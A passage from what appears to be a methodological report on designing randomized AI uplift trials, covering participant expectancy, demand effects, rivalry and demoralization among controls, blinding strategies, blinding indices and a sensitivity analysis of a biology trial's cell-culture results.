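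METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent believed AI had made them three times as fast, while the median estimate of the gain in the value of their work was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group it examined. METR suspects that their answers were more accurate because they knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, but concedes that they may have overcorrected. Orne expected a similar reaction from participants who know too much about a study's purpose.

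### Whether instructions cause over-reliance

In METR's first trial, using AI too much was probably a greater problem than trusting it too much. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and three quarters said they read every line of AI-written code. But one developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before throwing the code away and starting again without AI.

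In a trial that measures time, overuse makes AI look worse, while careless trust can make it look better. Lijo models a worker who searches an AI's draft for errors and checks less if she thinks errors are rare. If she underestimates the error rate by a factor of *m*, and finding an error takes κ minutes on average, her excessive trust costs

κ × (m − 1 − ln m)

minutes per task once someone has dealt with the errors she missed. With κ = 5 and m = 10, she appears to save about 12 minutes but really loses about 33. This assumes that the error rate is high enough to make some checking worthwhile even for her.

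METR's time measure would reflect part of this drawback, because it includes time spent on corrections after another programmer has reviewed the work. Those corrections took 14.9 minutes per task with AI and 9.7 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

Experiments on simpler tasks show more directly that assigning people to use AI can change their later behavior. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had participants complete two short tasks either with a chatbot or alone, then choose whether to use the chatbot on two easy tasks. Those who had started with AI used it 44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. The group that started with AI was also more likely to believe that AI was faster. In a separate experiment, using AI on easy tasks made people about ten seconds slower.

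In another of Yu and colleagues' experiments, people who could choose freely from the start used AI on 38% of easy tasks, which is between the rates for people first told to use AI and people first told to work alone. Telling people to work alone may therefore have discouraged later AI use at least as much as telling them to use AI encouraged it, but the samples and procedures differed, so this comparison is only suggestive. Participants given an instruction also gained practice with the method they had to use, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of practice from that of the instruction.

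It is also unclear whether requiring people to use AI changes their performance. People who chose to use AI were not clearly faster than those who chose to work alone. When researchers assigned AI use at random, it saved an average of 7.5 seconds across all tasks, which was not statistically significant either. These results do not directly compare required with optional use, because different people took part and those who chose AI may have differed from those who did not.

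People can rely too little on AI when they know researchers will look at how they use it. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), some participants were told that a member of the research team would review how they used an AI's recommendations. They followed the recommendations less often than the other participants and got fewer answers right, although everyone had the same financial incentive to perform well. Uplift trials routinely log participants' chats, so the same concern could lead people to ignore good advice and make the AI look less useful.

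Zhang and colleagues encouraged participants to use AI and recorded what they did with it. The encouragement may have caused over-reliance, or it may only have offset participants' reluctance to be seen depending on AI. To tell which, an experiment would have to vary the encouragement while keeping the AI, the tasks and the monitoring the same.

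## Trial designs that reduce participants' reactions

Researchers can design a trial to prevent some of these reactions, but they first have to decide which ones to prevent. An open trial's estimate combines the effect of having AI with the reactions of participants in both arms, and there are serious arguments for keeping some of those reactions in the estimate.

### Whether expectancy belongs in the estimate

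Paskov and colleagues write that behavior caused by people's expectations about AI can be treated either as a distortion to remove or as a normal part of using AI. The case for removing it is that the trial should measure what the model can do. Participants' optimism depends on news coverage, advertising and the wording of the recruitment notice, so an estimate that includes it could change within a year even if the model stayed the same. Developers can also do little about optimism, because even if they stop a model from answering dangerous questions, a would-be attacker could still get the same confidence from a useless chatbot.

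The argument for keeping expectancy in the estimate is that real attackers also know they have AI. If that knowledge leads someone to start a project they would otherwise have thought hopeless, and they succeed, the model's release contributed to the attack. Hardly anyone outside a trial has neutral expectations of AI, so a government trying to predict harm may find an estimate that includes expectancy more useful than a measure of the model alone.

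Chassang, Snowberg and colleagues (2015), in *Accounting for Behavior in Treatment Effects*, divide the effect differently. They imagine an antidepressant that relieves social anxiety and therefore helps only patients who go out more. Patients who expect to be on the drug go out more, and the drug then works. Chassang and colleagues count this combined benefit as part of the drug's value, because nobody could get it without the drug. They exclude any benefit that going out would have brought on its own. By the same reasoning, an uplift estimate should include gains from persistence that pays off only because the chatbot gives good answers, but not gains from persistence that would have worked as well with a search engine.

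Even someone who wants to keep expectancy in the estimate has no reason to keep the control arm's reaction to the trial. Let N now stand for the ordinary outlook of a person who works without the AI and has no other group to envy or beat. The realistic effect is then

realistic effect = E[Y(1, AI)] − E[Y(0, N)],

and an open trial reports

open estimate = realistic effect − control arm's reaction.

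As before, demoralization makes the estimate too high and rivalry makes it too low. Neither error reflects conditions outside the trial, because an attacker working without AI has not been randomly denied it or spent eight weeks near people who have chatbots.

Discouragement is a partial exception, because people whom a chatbot refuses to help may also become discouraged, and a trial of safeguards should include that effect. In the AI arm, the estimate can likewise include the effect of ordinary confidence in AI, but it should exclude the effect of wanting to please the researchers.

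### Wording and disclosure

The easiest precaution is to describe the study neutrally. A notice could invite people to a study of "how people carry out biology tasks with digital tools" and leave out the word "uplift". This should reduce hypothesis guessing, and it may also change who applies. A notice that advertises cutting-edge AI attracts enthusiasts, and the half of them assigned to work without AI have the most reason to be disappointed.

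Neutral wording probably does less to change what participants think of AI itself. In the sham AI experiments, even describing the system as harmful hardly lowered expectations. None of the biology or software trials described earlier compared different recruitment notices, so the benefit of neutral wording in an uplift trial is unknown.

Researchers can also reveal the treatment but withhold the hypothesis. *Considerations of trial design and conduct in behavioral interventions*, a guide to trials of treatments for chronic pain, gives the example of a study that seems to be about symptoms but is really about whether patients stick to the treatment. This is harder when the main question is whether AI helps, because most people would guess that, so the approach suits secondary questions better. For example, participants who think a trial is only about task success have less reason to change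 how carefully they check the AI's advice.

Withholding information raises ethical problems, particularly in research on misuse. Some people would refuse to take part in a study of biological weapons risk, or to help an AI developer, and a vague description prevents them from making that choice. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* requires an ethics board's approval and a debriefing for any deception.

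A consent form can say that researchers will not explain some of the aims until the end. That is more defensible than making a false statement, such as telling controls that nobody in the study has AI. If participants can withdraw their data after the debriefing, more may do so in one arm than in the other. Researchers who run several groups in succession also have to delay the debriefing, or early participants may tell later ones what the study is about.

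### Control groups that do not hear about the AI arm

In 1979 the statistician Marvin Zelen proposed randomly assigning patients before asking for consent, then asking only those assigned to the new treatment. The others receive their usual care and need not be told about the new treatment. In a related design, the within-cohort trial, people first join a long-term study and agree to regular measurements. Researchers then offer a treatment to a random selection of them and use the rest as controls.

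An uplift trial could work similarly. Everyone would join a study of how people do certain tasks with a computer and the internet, and researchers would later invite a random half to use an AI. Controls who don't hear about the invitation have no AI group to envy or compete with. This design therefore addresses rivalry and demoralization more directly than any other, but it doesn't address expectancy in the AI arm.

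Some people will decline the invitation, and researchers must still count them in the AI arm to keep the comparison fair. If 80% accept and AI raises their success by 10 percentage points, the measured difference is 8 points. Detecting it takes about 56% more participants than if everyone accepted (1 ÷ 0.8²).

The larger difficulty is keeping the trial secret. Control participants who normally use a chatbot will notice that they can't. Researchers could make the ban less conspicuous by including it among other rules, such as bans on paid services and help from friends, but over eight weeks someone is likely to talk. Ethics boards may also object to running a trial without telling participants that they are in one. Chassang and colleagues note that US drug regulators and review committees require researchers to tell participants their probability of treatment, which this design conceals. None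 of the uplift trials described earlier used this design.

Companies sometimes create similar conditions without a formal experiment. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that firms often release new technology in phases because they can't give it to everyone at once. If the order depends on something like geography or server capacity rather than workers' ability, researchers can compare workers who already have the tool with those still waiting. Those waiting may not know about any study, and they expect to get the tool eventually. This could work for office software, but not for testing whether a model helps people make pathogens, because no company will release an unsafeguarded model to the public for that purpose.

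### Making the control arm less discouraging

When controls must know about the AI arm, researchers can try to make being a control more acceptable. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists offering them AI access after the study as one way to do this. The promise makes the assignment fairer and might reduce resentment, but it also reminds controls of what they lack. It means little to controls who can already buy a similar chatbot, and researchers can hardly promise novices a model without safeguards against biological misuse.

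*STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that training only the AI arm to use AI could also teach its members some biology, and suggests training both arms. But teaching controls to use a tool they will not get is a strong cue, as in the Active Site trial. Controls could instead spend the same time learning to search and evaluate sources, but equal time does not create equal expectations, as Boot and colleagues warn about active controls. Another option is to recruit people who already use AI well and need no training, although those assigned to the control arm may miss AI more than less experienced users would.

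Training could also reduce over-reliance on AI. Experts interviewed for *STREAM (ChemBio)* said that participants usually use AI less than researchers expect, but some forget they can still use the rest of the internet. A lesson on when to check the AI against other sources would address both problems, though the trial would then measure the effect of AI on people with that training.

Separating the arms gives controls fewer chances to compare themselves with AI users and makes cheating harder. The experts interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested staggering schedules, recruiting from different locations, and using restricted laptops. Recruiting everyone from one workplace has the opposite effect because colleagues talk to each other.

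Researchers can go further and assign whole groups to one condition, so that a control participant never meets an AI user. The cost is precision. If each group has *m* people, and a share ρ of the variation in results lies between groups, the trial needs

1 + (m − 1)ρ

times as many participants. With groups of ten and a ρ of 0.05, the factor is 1.45, so 150 people provide about as much information as 103 people assigned individually. Separation also cannot remove what controls already learned from the consent form.

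### Pay for results

A bonus for success gives a discouraged participant a reason to continue. It also makes the trial more realistic if the people of concern are highly motivated, which is why *STREAM (ChemBio)* suggests hourly pay with bonuses for reaching milestones. Some evidence supports this approach. In de Quidt and colleagues' key-pressing task, people paid by the point responded much less to requests to change their effort than people who were not.

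The same bonus tempts control participants to use AI secretly. Paskov and colleagues call this a fundamental trade-off and note that contamination may matter less when participants have little to gain.

A bonus for success is also worth less to controls. If the bonus is $1,000 and 20% of the AI arm succeeds compared with 10% of the control arm, the expected bonus is $200 for an average AI user and $100 for an average control. Researchers could instead give the same number of prizes to the best performers in each arm, so that both arms have equal chances of winning. But a control who secretly used AI would then have a large advantage over the other controls, so this design needs good monitoring. Paskov and colleagues' experts also proposed an amnesty after the trial, in which participants can admit breaking the rules without penalty.

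### Matched interfaces and the 2026 guidelines

A participant with AI may also have a better-designed screen, a place to keep notes or a more pleasant tool. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* addresses this with a "placeholder" interface for controls, which has the same layout as the AI version but no working AI features. Researchers should match the two versions for complexity and access to information, and test both before the trial.

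Giving both arms a matching interface separates the effect of the AI from the effect of the software around it. It does not blind anyone, and a grayed-out chat box could remind controls of their disadvantage whenever they look at the screen. A search box in the same place would provoke less of a reaction. Matching can also conflict with a safety trial's purpose. *STREAM (ChemBio)* points out that people use AI more when the interface is easy and enjoyable, so a plain interface that suits both arms might make a dangerous model look less useful than it is.

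The guidelines also require researchers to justify the control condition, which can be no tool, a placebo interface, an alternative tool or standard practice. An alternative tool should cause the least resentment. Standard practice is the most realistic, but it increasingly includes some AI. One of Paskov and colleagues' experts pointed out that programmers had autocomplete before Copilot, an AI coding assistant, so the meaning of "without AI" depends on which tools the trial takes away.

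Under the guidelines, researchers should report separately whether participants, staff, graders and analysts knew the assignments, and state plainly when blinding was impossible. Graders should practice on sample work and reach a minimum level of agreement, such as an intraclass correlation above 0.70. These rules make a trial easier to judge but do little to reduce participants' reactions. The guidelines tell researchers to address Hawthorne effects, novelty and unequal motivation without explaining how, and nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines in full improves a study.

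### Blinded comparisons between models

Researchers can blind participants much more effectively if everyone gets an AI. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), people preparing for a medical appointment used either a specially designed AI agent or a chatbot with minimal instructions. Because both groups had AI, there was less reason for rivalry or demoralization. But a comparison like this cannot show whether either group prepared better than it would have without AI.

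In an uplift trial, researchers could tell all participants that they will use one of several models, but not which one. The choice of comparison model determines what the trial measures.

| Comparison model | Question the trial answers | What could reveal the assignment |
|---|---|---|
| An older public model | How much does the new model add to what people can already use? | Outdated knowledge, a familiar writing style |
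| A smaller model | How much does greater capability help? | Faster replies, more obvious mistakes |
| The same model with safeguards | How much help do the safeguards remove? | Refusals |

Researchers can disguise some of these signs by giving the models the same name and interface, slowing down the faster one, and instructing both not to identify themselves. Refusals are harder to disguise. Researchers can warn everyone that the assistant may decline some requests, but participants whose assistant never does will eventually notice. Safeguards that produce harmless, unhelpful answers instead of refusals are less conspicuous.

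Participants may still work out that they have the better model because it helps them more. The confidence they gain from its good answers results from the model's ability, and real users would gain it too. Blinding therefore mainly needs to prevent differences in expectations that come from a label or from the researchers.

The design has a more basic limitation. The total effect of a new model is

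new model − internet only = (new model − old model) + (old model − internet only).

Blinding protects only the comparison between the new model and the old one. Suppose that 10% of people succeed with the internet alone, 25% with the old model and 30% with the new one. The blinded comparison would show a gain of 5 percentage points, although the new model's full advantage over the internet is 20. Using a weaker comparison model brings the result closer to 20, but participants can easily recognize a model that gives almost no help.

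The smaller number may be the relevant one when deciding whether to release a model. If anyone can already download the old model, withholding the new one prevents only the additional 5 points. But a series of small increases can add up unnoticed, which one of Paskov and colleagues' experts called a "boiling frog" problem. If a developer tightens its safeguards only when a model adds 10 points over its predecessor, four successive models that each add 4 points will never trigger the rule, even though together they add 16.

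Detecting small differences also requires large trials. With a 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, a trial needs about 60 people per arm to distinguish 10% from 30%, but about 1,250 per arm to distinguish 25% from 30%. With the 0.5% threshold that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets for new claims about AI, the second figure rises to about 2,100. The median uplift study has 110 participants in total, far too few to detect a five-point difference.

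A trial with three arms (internet only, old model and new model) would provide both estimates. Reactions to going without AI could still bias comparisons with the internet arm, but not the comparison between models. Developers would have to keep both models unchanged throughout the trial, because an unannounced update to either would change the measured difference between them.

### Hiding the source of the help

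Another way to blind participants is to give them something an AI has already written. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025) randomly assigned 43 people to carry out a research idea from either an LLM or a human expert. The ideas were anonymous, everyone had the same instructions, and the reviewers didn't know the source either. Participants had three months to run the experiments and write a four-page paper.

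This shows that blinding is possible even in a long project that depends on participants' effort. A biology trial could similarly give everyone written guidance in the same format, produced by an AI for some and drawn from ordinary web sources for others. Neither group would feel deprived of a chatbot or try to please the researchers by doing well with one. But participants could not ask follow-up questions or show the AI a photograph of a failed experiment, so the trial would measure the quality of the AI's written advice and miss much of what access to a chatbot offers.

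### Varying the chance of treatment

In *Selective trials* (2012), the economists Sylvain Chassang, Gerard Padró i Miquel and Erik Snowberg proposed a way to separate a treatment's effect from the effect of changes in participants' effort. In their model, participants decide how hard to work based on what they believe about the treatment. Researchers can't fully observe that effort, but they can influence it by changing participants' chance of receiving the treatment.

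Chassang and colleagues later described a simple version for blinded trials. Researchers first randomly give each participant a low or a high chance of treatment and tell her what it is. They then assign the treatment with that probability without revealing the result. A participant's outcome is

baseline + t × T + e(p) × B + t × e(p) × I,

where *t* is 1 if she receives the treatment and 0 if she doesn't, and *e(p)* is how much she changes her behavior when her chance of treatment is *p*. T is the effect of the treatment alone, B is the effect of the behavior alone, and I is the extra effect of combining them.

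The method works only if participants can't tell what they received, so in AI research it suits comparisons between models. In this invented example, participants have either a 25% or a 75% chance of getting the newer model.

| Chance of the newer model | Success with the older model | Success with the newer model |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20% | 24% |
| 75% | 23% | 32% |

At low odds, the newer model raises success by 4 percentage points. Among people who have the older model, higher odds raise success by 3 points, which is the effect of changed behavior alone. At high odds, the newer model raises success by 9 points, so the interaction is 9 − 4 = 5 points. A conventional trial would have produced one estimate, which would have depended on the odds the researchers chose.

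As of 2015 nobody had run such a trial, so Chassang and colleagues compared six existing antidepressant trials in which patients' chance of receiving the drug ranged from 50% to 70%. Fewer patients dropped out when the chance was higher. For paroxetine, neither the drug nor changed behavior had a clear effect alone, but together they reduced depression by an additional 3.4 points on a standard scale (p < 0.03). For imipramine, changed behavior alone improved depression by 5.1 points, and there was no clear interaction between the drug and behavior.

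Chassang and colleagues call these results only suggestive, because the trials could have differed in other ways. Only one paroxetine trial had a low chance of treatment and only one imipramine trial had a high one, so any peculiarity of either trial could look like an effect of the chance of treatment.

The design also needs more participants than an ordinary trial with equal arms. With assignment probabilities of 25% and 75%, it needs about a third more if the analysis compares only people who had the same probability. Measuring an interaction as large as the main effect takes more than five times as many participants as the ordinary trial.

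Varying the odds of being assigned AI could also be useful in an open trial. Participants there know whether they have AI, so the odds don't affect that belief, but controls may be more disappointed if they had a 75% chance of getting AI than if they had a 25% chance. If controls who had the better odds perform worse, disappointment is a likely cause. This comparison would not measure the control arm's whole reaction, since even people with low odds may feel deprived.

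### Randomizing people or tasks

Researchers can assign people to a condition for the whole trial or randomize each of their tasks separately, as METR did with programmers. Randomizing tasks limits how long anyone goes without AI, so it should reduce lasting demoralization. It also lets researchers compare each person's results with and without AI. If people's results on two tasks have a correlation of 0.5, a trial in which everyone does one task with AI and one without needs about a quarter as many people as a trial in which each person does a single task.

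But participants can then see what the researchers are comparing, and one task can affect their effort on the next. They may also withhold tasks they don't want to do without AI, as METR found. METR considered using a fixed set of tasks, which would prevent withholding but wouldn't stop participants from putting less effort into the tasks they dislike.

Randomizing people rather than tasks lets researchers tell the control group little about the AI and avoids effects that carry over from one task to the next. Carryover matters most when participants are learning. A novice who has learned cell culture from a chatbot cannot forget it before attempting the task without one, so an eight-week laboratory trial has to randomize people. Randomizing tasks works better for experts who have many short, separate tasks and are willing to do some of them without AI.

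Assigning longer periods is a compromise. A programmer might work with AI for two weeks and without it for the next two, in random order. Fewer switches give one condition fewer chances to affect the other, and researchers can discard the first day or two after each switch. But two weeks is long enough for someone who depends on AI to postpone her hardest work until she gets the AI back, so researchers would need to assign tasks to each period in advance.

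## Measuring the reactions and testing how much they could change a result

Good design cannot prevent every reaction, so researchers also need to find out how participants reacted. They can question participants, log their work, add groups that hear different things about the AI, and recalculate the result under different assumptions.

### Expectations before and after assignment

It is best to start asking about expectations before random assignment, when each participant can estimate her chance of finishing the task with AI and her chance without it. After she learns her arm, but before she starts work, she estimates her chance again for the condition she is in. If a control participant's estimate of her chance without AI falls from 40% to 25%, learning her assignment has probably discouraged her.

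The second question must be asked early. Petroff, Bacak and colleagues (2024), in *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials*, recommend asking patients about their treatment soon after randomization, before its effects can influence their answers. A chatbot's effects begin with its first useful reply, so Active Site's "baseline" survey, given in the fifth session, came too late for this purpose. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises researchers to measure attitudes to AI, motivation, confidence and performance on a practice task before participants learn their assignment.

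A change in expectations doesn't prove that performance changed, since sham AI raised expectations considerably but barely raised performance. The questions about participants' reactions are also cues, so researchers could ask them of only a random half of the participants and check whether that half performs differently. A small trial would detect only a large difference.

### Questions about the study's purpose

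Researchers should ask participants what the study was about after the last task and before any survey that mentions AI. As Orne advised, they should start with an open question, such as "What do you think this study was trying to find out?" They can then ask what result participants think the researchers hoped for. A list of possible hypotheses should come last, because people may recognize one they would never have thought of themselves. That may be one reason nobody guessed the purpose of Tabach's writing experiment from an open question, while many of Mummolo and Peterson's respondents picked the right hypothesis from a list.

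Participants can guess a study's purpose correctly without acting on the guess. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) describes a field experiment during the 2024 US elections in which 73% of respondents named the creators' effect on political attitudes as one purpose of the study. The researchers used official turnout records to identify the 28% of participants who claimed to have voted but had not, since these people seemed most likely to give answers that would please the researchers. The experiment's effects on this group were nearly identical to those on people who had reported accurately.

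An uplift trial could include a similar check. Before assignment, researchers could ask participants to report something verifiable, such as course grades, and later see whether the difference between the arms is larger among those who exaggerated. This would be only a rough test, because people may exaggerate their grades without wanting to help the researchers.

### Motivation and unfairness

Researchers can also ask control participants how disappointed they are with their assignment, whether they think it was fair, and whether they are trying to match the AI users. Both arms should answer the same general questions about motivation, preferably on a form that laboratory staff will not see, because control participants may not want to tell the people who hand out their materials that they have stopped trying.

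Resentment may be a result of failure instead of its cause, so researchers should ask participants about it early and repeatedly. If controls who felt cheated in week 2 made fewer attempts in week 3 than equally successful controls who didn't feel cheated, it becomes more plausible that demoralization reduced their effort. It would still not be certain, because people who resent their assignment may differ in other ways. Active Site could run a related test with the beliefs it recorded in week 2.

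### Time, attempts and dropout

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends logging when participants start and finish, how long they are active or idle, how often they revise their work and how often they query the AI. Each of these records can be interpreted in more than one way.

| Record, compared between arms | What it can reveal | What it leaves uncertain |
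|---|---|---|
| Active time on the task | Whether one arm worked for less time | Whether people eased off or the AI saved them time |
| Attempts, including those of people who never succeeded | Whether one arm stopped trying sooner | Whether they were discouraged or sensibly chose another task |
| Share of failed attempts followed by another | How people responded to setbacks | Whether AI users were keener or had simply received a new idea to try |
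| Dropout and its timing | Whether one arm lost more people | Why they left, and how hard the others were working |

Dropout is easy to misread without an exit interview. At Active Site, two people in the AI arm withdrew within 48 hours of the start, having never used the AI. Someone who didn't know which arm they were in might have attributed their withdrawal to disappointment at not getting AI.

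### Why adjusting for effort can mislead

Under the guidelines, researchers should report results both with and without controls for time. If the arms differ in effort, controlling for time by comparing only people who worked equally long can give a badly wrong result, because the assignment may have changed how long they worked.

Suppose half the people in each arm are strong and have a 40% chance of success, while the other half are weak and have a 10% chance. Neither AI nor persistence affects these chances, so 25% of each arm succeeds. In the control arm the weak participants give up early, while in the AI arm everybody keeps going. Among people who kept going, 40% of controls succeed but only 25% of AI users do. Researchers who adjusted for persistence would wrongly conclude that AI had lowered success by 15 percentage points.

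Adjustment can also remove a real benefit, such as the success of people who kept going because the chatbot gave good answers.

Excluding people with poor attendance raises the same problem. Hong and colleagues also analyzed separately the 64 people in each arm who met the attendance rule. Among them, 79.7% of AI users and 62.5% of controls succeeded at cell culture, and the p-value fell from 0.059 with all participants to 0.025. The ratio of success rates hardly changed, from 1.25 to 1.28, and the arms lost similar numbers of people, so the exclusions may have done little harm. But randomization no longer guarantees that the remaining groups are comparable, so Hong and colleagues were right to make the analysis of all participants their main one.

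Researchers can safely adjust for skill or expectations measured before assignment, which usually makes the estimate more precise. They should report effort measured after assignment as a separate outcome.

### Bang's blinding index

In blinded trials, researchers often ask participants which treatment they think they received. In 2004 the biostatistician Heejung Bang and colleagues proposed a way to summarize the answers for each arm:

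**blinding index = (correct guesses − wrong guesses) ÷ everyone who answered, including "don't know".**

The index runs from −1, when everyone guesses wrong, to 1, when everyone guesses right. Zero means right and wrong guesses balance, as they would if people guessed at random.

*Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials* (Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang, 2025) applies the index to a trial in which cardiologists reviewed heart assessments made by either an AI or a sonographer, a specialist in ultrasound. For the AI's assessments, the cardiologists guessed right 557 times and wrong 427 times, and answered "don't know" 756 times. The index is (557 − 427) ÷ 1,740 = 0.07. For the sonographers' assessments it was 0.09, so the cardiologists could hardly tell the two apart. Uplift researchers could use the index to test whether their graders recognize chatbot prose.

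*A New Framework for Interpreting the Outcomes* explains that Bang's index gives more weight to definite answers because people may say "don't know" merely to seem balanced. But "don't know" answers still pull the index toward zero, and their number depends on how staff ask the question. In one trial of a heart procedure, 29% of patients at one site and 72% at another said they didn't know. Petroff and colleagues would therefore leave out the "don't know" option.

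They also object that the index can indicate that blinding failed when it worked. In one acupuncture trial, 33 of 44 patients given real acupuncture and 36 of 45 given a sham guessed that theirs was real. Bang's index is 0.50 for the first group and −0.60 for the second, both far outside the usual informal limits of ±0.2 or ±0.3, even though the two groups believed nearly the same thing. Petroff and colleagues instead subtract the share of the sham group that guessed "real" from the share of the real-acupuncture group that did, 75% − 80% = −5 percentage points, and conclude that the blinding was successful.

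### Adapting the index to an open trial

In an open uplift trial, everyone knows her arm. If all 77 people in an AI arm answer correctly, the index is (77 − 0) ÷ 77 = 1, which researchers could have predicted without asking. They can ask about the hypothesis instead and calculate for each arm:

**hypothesis index = (people who think the researchers expect AI to help − people who think they expect it not to help) ÷ everyone who answered.**

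Suppose that 56 of 80 AI users think the researchers expect AI to help, 8 think the researchers expect it not to help, and 16 don't know. The index for AI users is (56 − 8) ÷ 80 = 0.60. If the numbers among 80 controls are 40, 16 and 24, the index for controls is 0.30.

The usual way of interpreting a blinding index does not work for unblinded AI uplift trials. Muñoz Laguna and colleagues note that when beliefs about treatment do not depend on the arm, the resulting bias is often negligible. That makes sense when both groups believe they received the same thing. But if participants in both arms guess that AI should help, those with AI would confirm the guess by trying harder and those without it by easing off. Two arms that both score 0.60 on the index could therefore produce more bias than two arms that score near zero.

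Researchers should report the index separately for each arm and should not apply the informal limits from blinded trials. The index measures only what participants believe about the hypothesis, so researchers still need the questions about motivation to judge whether participants wanted to act on that belief.

### Groups that hear opposite predictions

Adding groups to the trial gives stronger evidence than questionnaires. Researchers can randomly split each arm into three groups and tell one that the researchers expect AI to help, another that they expect it not to, and the third nothing. This adapts the bounding method of de Quidt and colleagues, who suggest that researchers studying a treatment effect can mention the comparison group in the message.

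In this invented example, participants partly behave as the message predicts.

| What participants hear | Success without AI | Success with AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers expect AI to help | 22% | 44% | 22 points |
| Nothing | 25% | 40% | 15 points |
| Researchers expect AI not to help | 27% | 37% | 10 points |

If the messages are at least as strong as the trial's own cues, the effect without demand lies between 10 and 22 points. Chance adds uncertainty to these limits, and the *Online Appendix* to de Quidt and colleagues' paper provides a program, demandbounds, that calculates confidence intervals for such limits.

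The limits in the table are valid only if the messages push each arm in the intended direction, and rivalry could prevent this. A control participant who hears that AI users should do better may work harder to prove the researchers wrong. Researchers should therefore estimate the message's effect in each arm separately. *Can Digital Aid Deliver During Humanitarian Crises?*, a 2023 study of aid to Afghans, did this after telling some participants what the researchers expected to find. In an uplift trial, controls who do better after hearing that AI should help would be direct evidence of rivalry.

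De Quidt and colleagues point out that their limits can fail if a message changes what people would do even if they had no wish to please the researchers. For example, the message "We expect AI to help" could make an AI user trust the chatbot more, which would combine an expectancy effect with demand.

Researchers also can't honestly tell two groups that they expect opposite results. De Quidt and colleagues avoided this problem by predicting the behavior of "participants who are shown these instructions", which include the message itself. Researchers could instead give each group a different true fact. Before the Active Site results were known, experts and skilled forecasters predicted that 27% of AI users and 12% of controls would complete the core tasks, far more than did. One group could be told the forecast and another the result, although this might affect participants' confidence in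 AI as well as their beliefs about what the researchers want.

This method requires a much larger trial. Splitting Active Site's 153 participants six ways would have left about 25 in each group, with one or two people per group completing the core tasks. The method suits short written tasks better. De Quidt and colleagues found that repeating a task with a message at the end of a study gave limits similar to those from separate groups, and a trial with short tasks could add a few such repeats.

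Researchers can use two simpler versions. The first is the worst-case test that Winichakul and colleagues ran with about 80 students per message. In an uplift trial, researchers would ask AI users to try less hard and controls to try harder, then check whether the conclusion still held. The second is to give both arms the same request to do well, to even out their motivation. When de Quidt and colleagues gave both groups matching messages in their key-pressing task, the estimated effect of pay stayed within 10% of the original. Matching requests work less well if one arm is already trying its hardest.

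### Crossing AI access with stated expectations

Messages about what researchers expect mainly test demand. To test expectancy, researchers can vary how likely they say participants are to succeed. In a *factorial* design, they assign AI access (with or without) and the message (neutral or encouraging) independently, which creates four groups.

Suppose 25% of participants succeed without AI and 40% with it after the neutral message, compared with 30% and 52% after the encouraging message. Encouragement adds 5 percentage points without AI and 12 with it. It therefore raises the estimated uplift by 7 points, which is the interaction.

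This design measures only part of the reaction to being in an open trial, because all four groups still know whether they have AI. Researchers can roughly estimate the effect of that knowledge if they also measure expectations. Suppose encouragement raises controls' estimates of their chances by 10 points and their actual success by 2 points, or 0.2 points of success per point of expectation. If learning their assignment had lowered their estimates by 15 points, it might have lowered their success by about 0.2 × 15 = 3 points. This assumes that encouragement works only by changing expectations and that lowering expectations reduces success as much as raising them increases it.

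Detecting an interaction takes a large sample. With N people in two equal groups and a standard deviation of σ, the standard error of the difference between the groups is 2σ/√N. With the same N people in four equal groups, the standard error of the interaction is 4σ/√N, twice as large. Because precision improves only with the square root of the sample size, detecting an interaction as large as the main effect takes four times as many people as detecting the main effect. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives the same figure. Detecting an interaction half as large as the main effect takes 16 times as many.

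A trial needs about 200 people in total to have an 80% chance of detecting an AI effect of 0.4 standard deviations at the 5% significance level. It would need about 800 to detect an interaction of 0.4 and about 3,100 to detect one of 0.2. An online trial might be able to recruit that many people, but an eight-week laboratory trial could not. Researchers with limited money could vary the message only among controls, whose reactions affect the ratio most.

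### A sensitivity calculation for the Active Site trial

When a trial has finished without any of these measures, researchers can still ask how large a reaction would have to be to change the conclusion. If *r* controls succeeded only because of rivalry and *d* failed only because of demoralization, the ratio without those reactions is

**adjusted ratio = AI success rate ÷ [(control successes − r + d) ÷ number of controls].**

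The table applies this to Active Site's results. Both reactions are assumed, and nobody has shown that either one changed any participant's result.

| Outcome | Assumption about controls | AI successes | Control successes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | No reaction (observed result) | 53 of 77 | 42 of 76 | 1.25 |
| Cell culture | Five succeeded because of rivalry | 53 of 77 | 37 of 76 | 1.41 |
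| Cell culture | Five failed because of demoralization | 53 of 77 | 47 of 76 | 1.11 |
| All three core tasks | No reaction (observed result) | 4 of 77 | 5 of 76 | 0.79 |
| All three core tasks | Three succeeded because of rivalry | 4 of 77 | 2 of 76 | 1.97 |
| All three core tasks | Three failed because of demoralization | 4 of 77 | 8 of 76 | 0.49 |

A moderate reaction by the controls would not explain all of the apparent benefit in cell culture. Demoralization would have to account for about ten of the 34 control failures to bring the ratio down to 1, and the workload and attendance records show no sign of discouragement on that scale. But smaller reactions in both arms could together explain nearly all of the benefit. If demoralization caused five of the control failures and confidence in the AI produced five of its users' successes, the ratio without these effects would be 1.01.

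Statistical significance is much more fragile. If one control participant who succeeded had failed instead, the one-sided p-value would have fallen from 0.059 to about 0.04, below the trial's threshold of 0.05. A single control participant who kept going out of rivalry could have made that difference, so it would be unwise to read much into the result missing the threshold.

Persistence probably mattered in cell culture. The estimated median time to success was 45 days for controls and 31 for AI users, and some controls succeeded only in the last week or so. A discouraged participant who gave up in the sixth week would have missed the chance of a late success.

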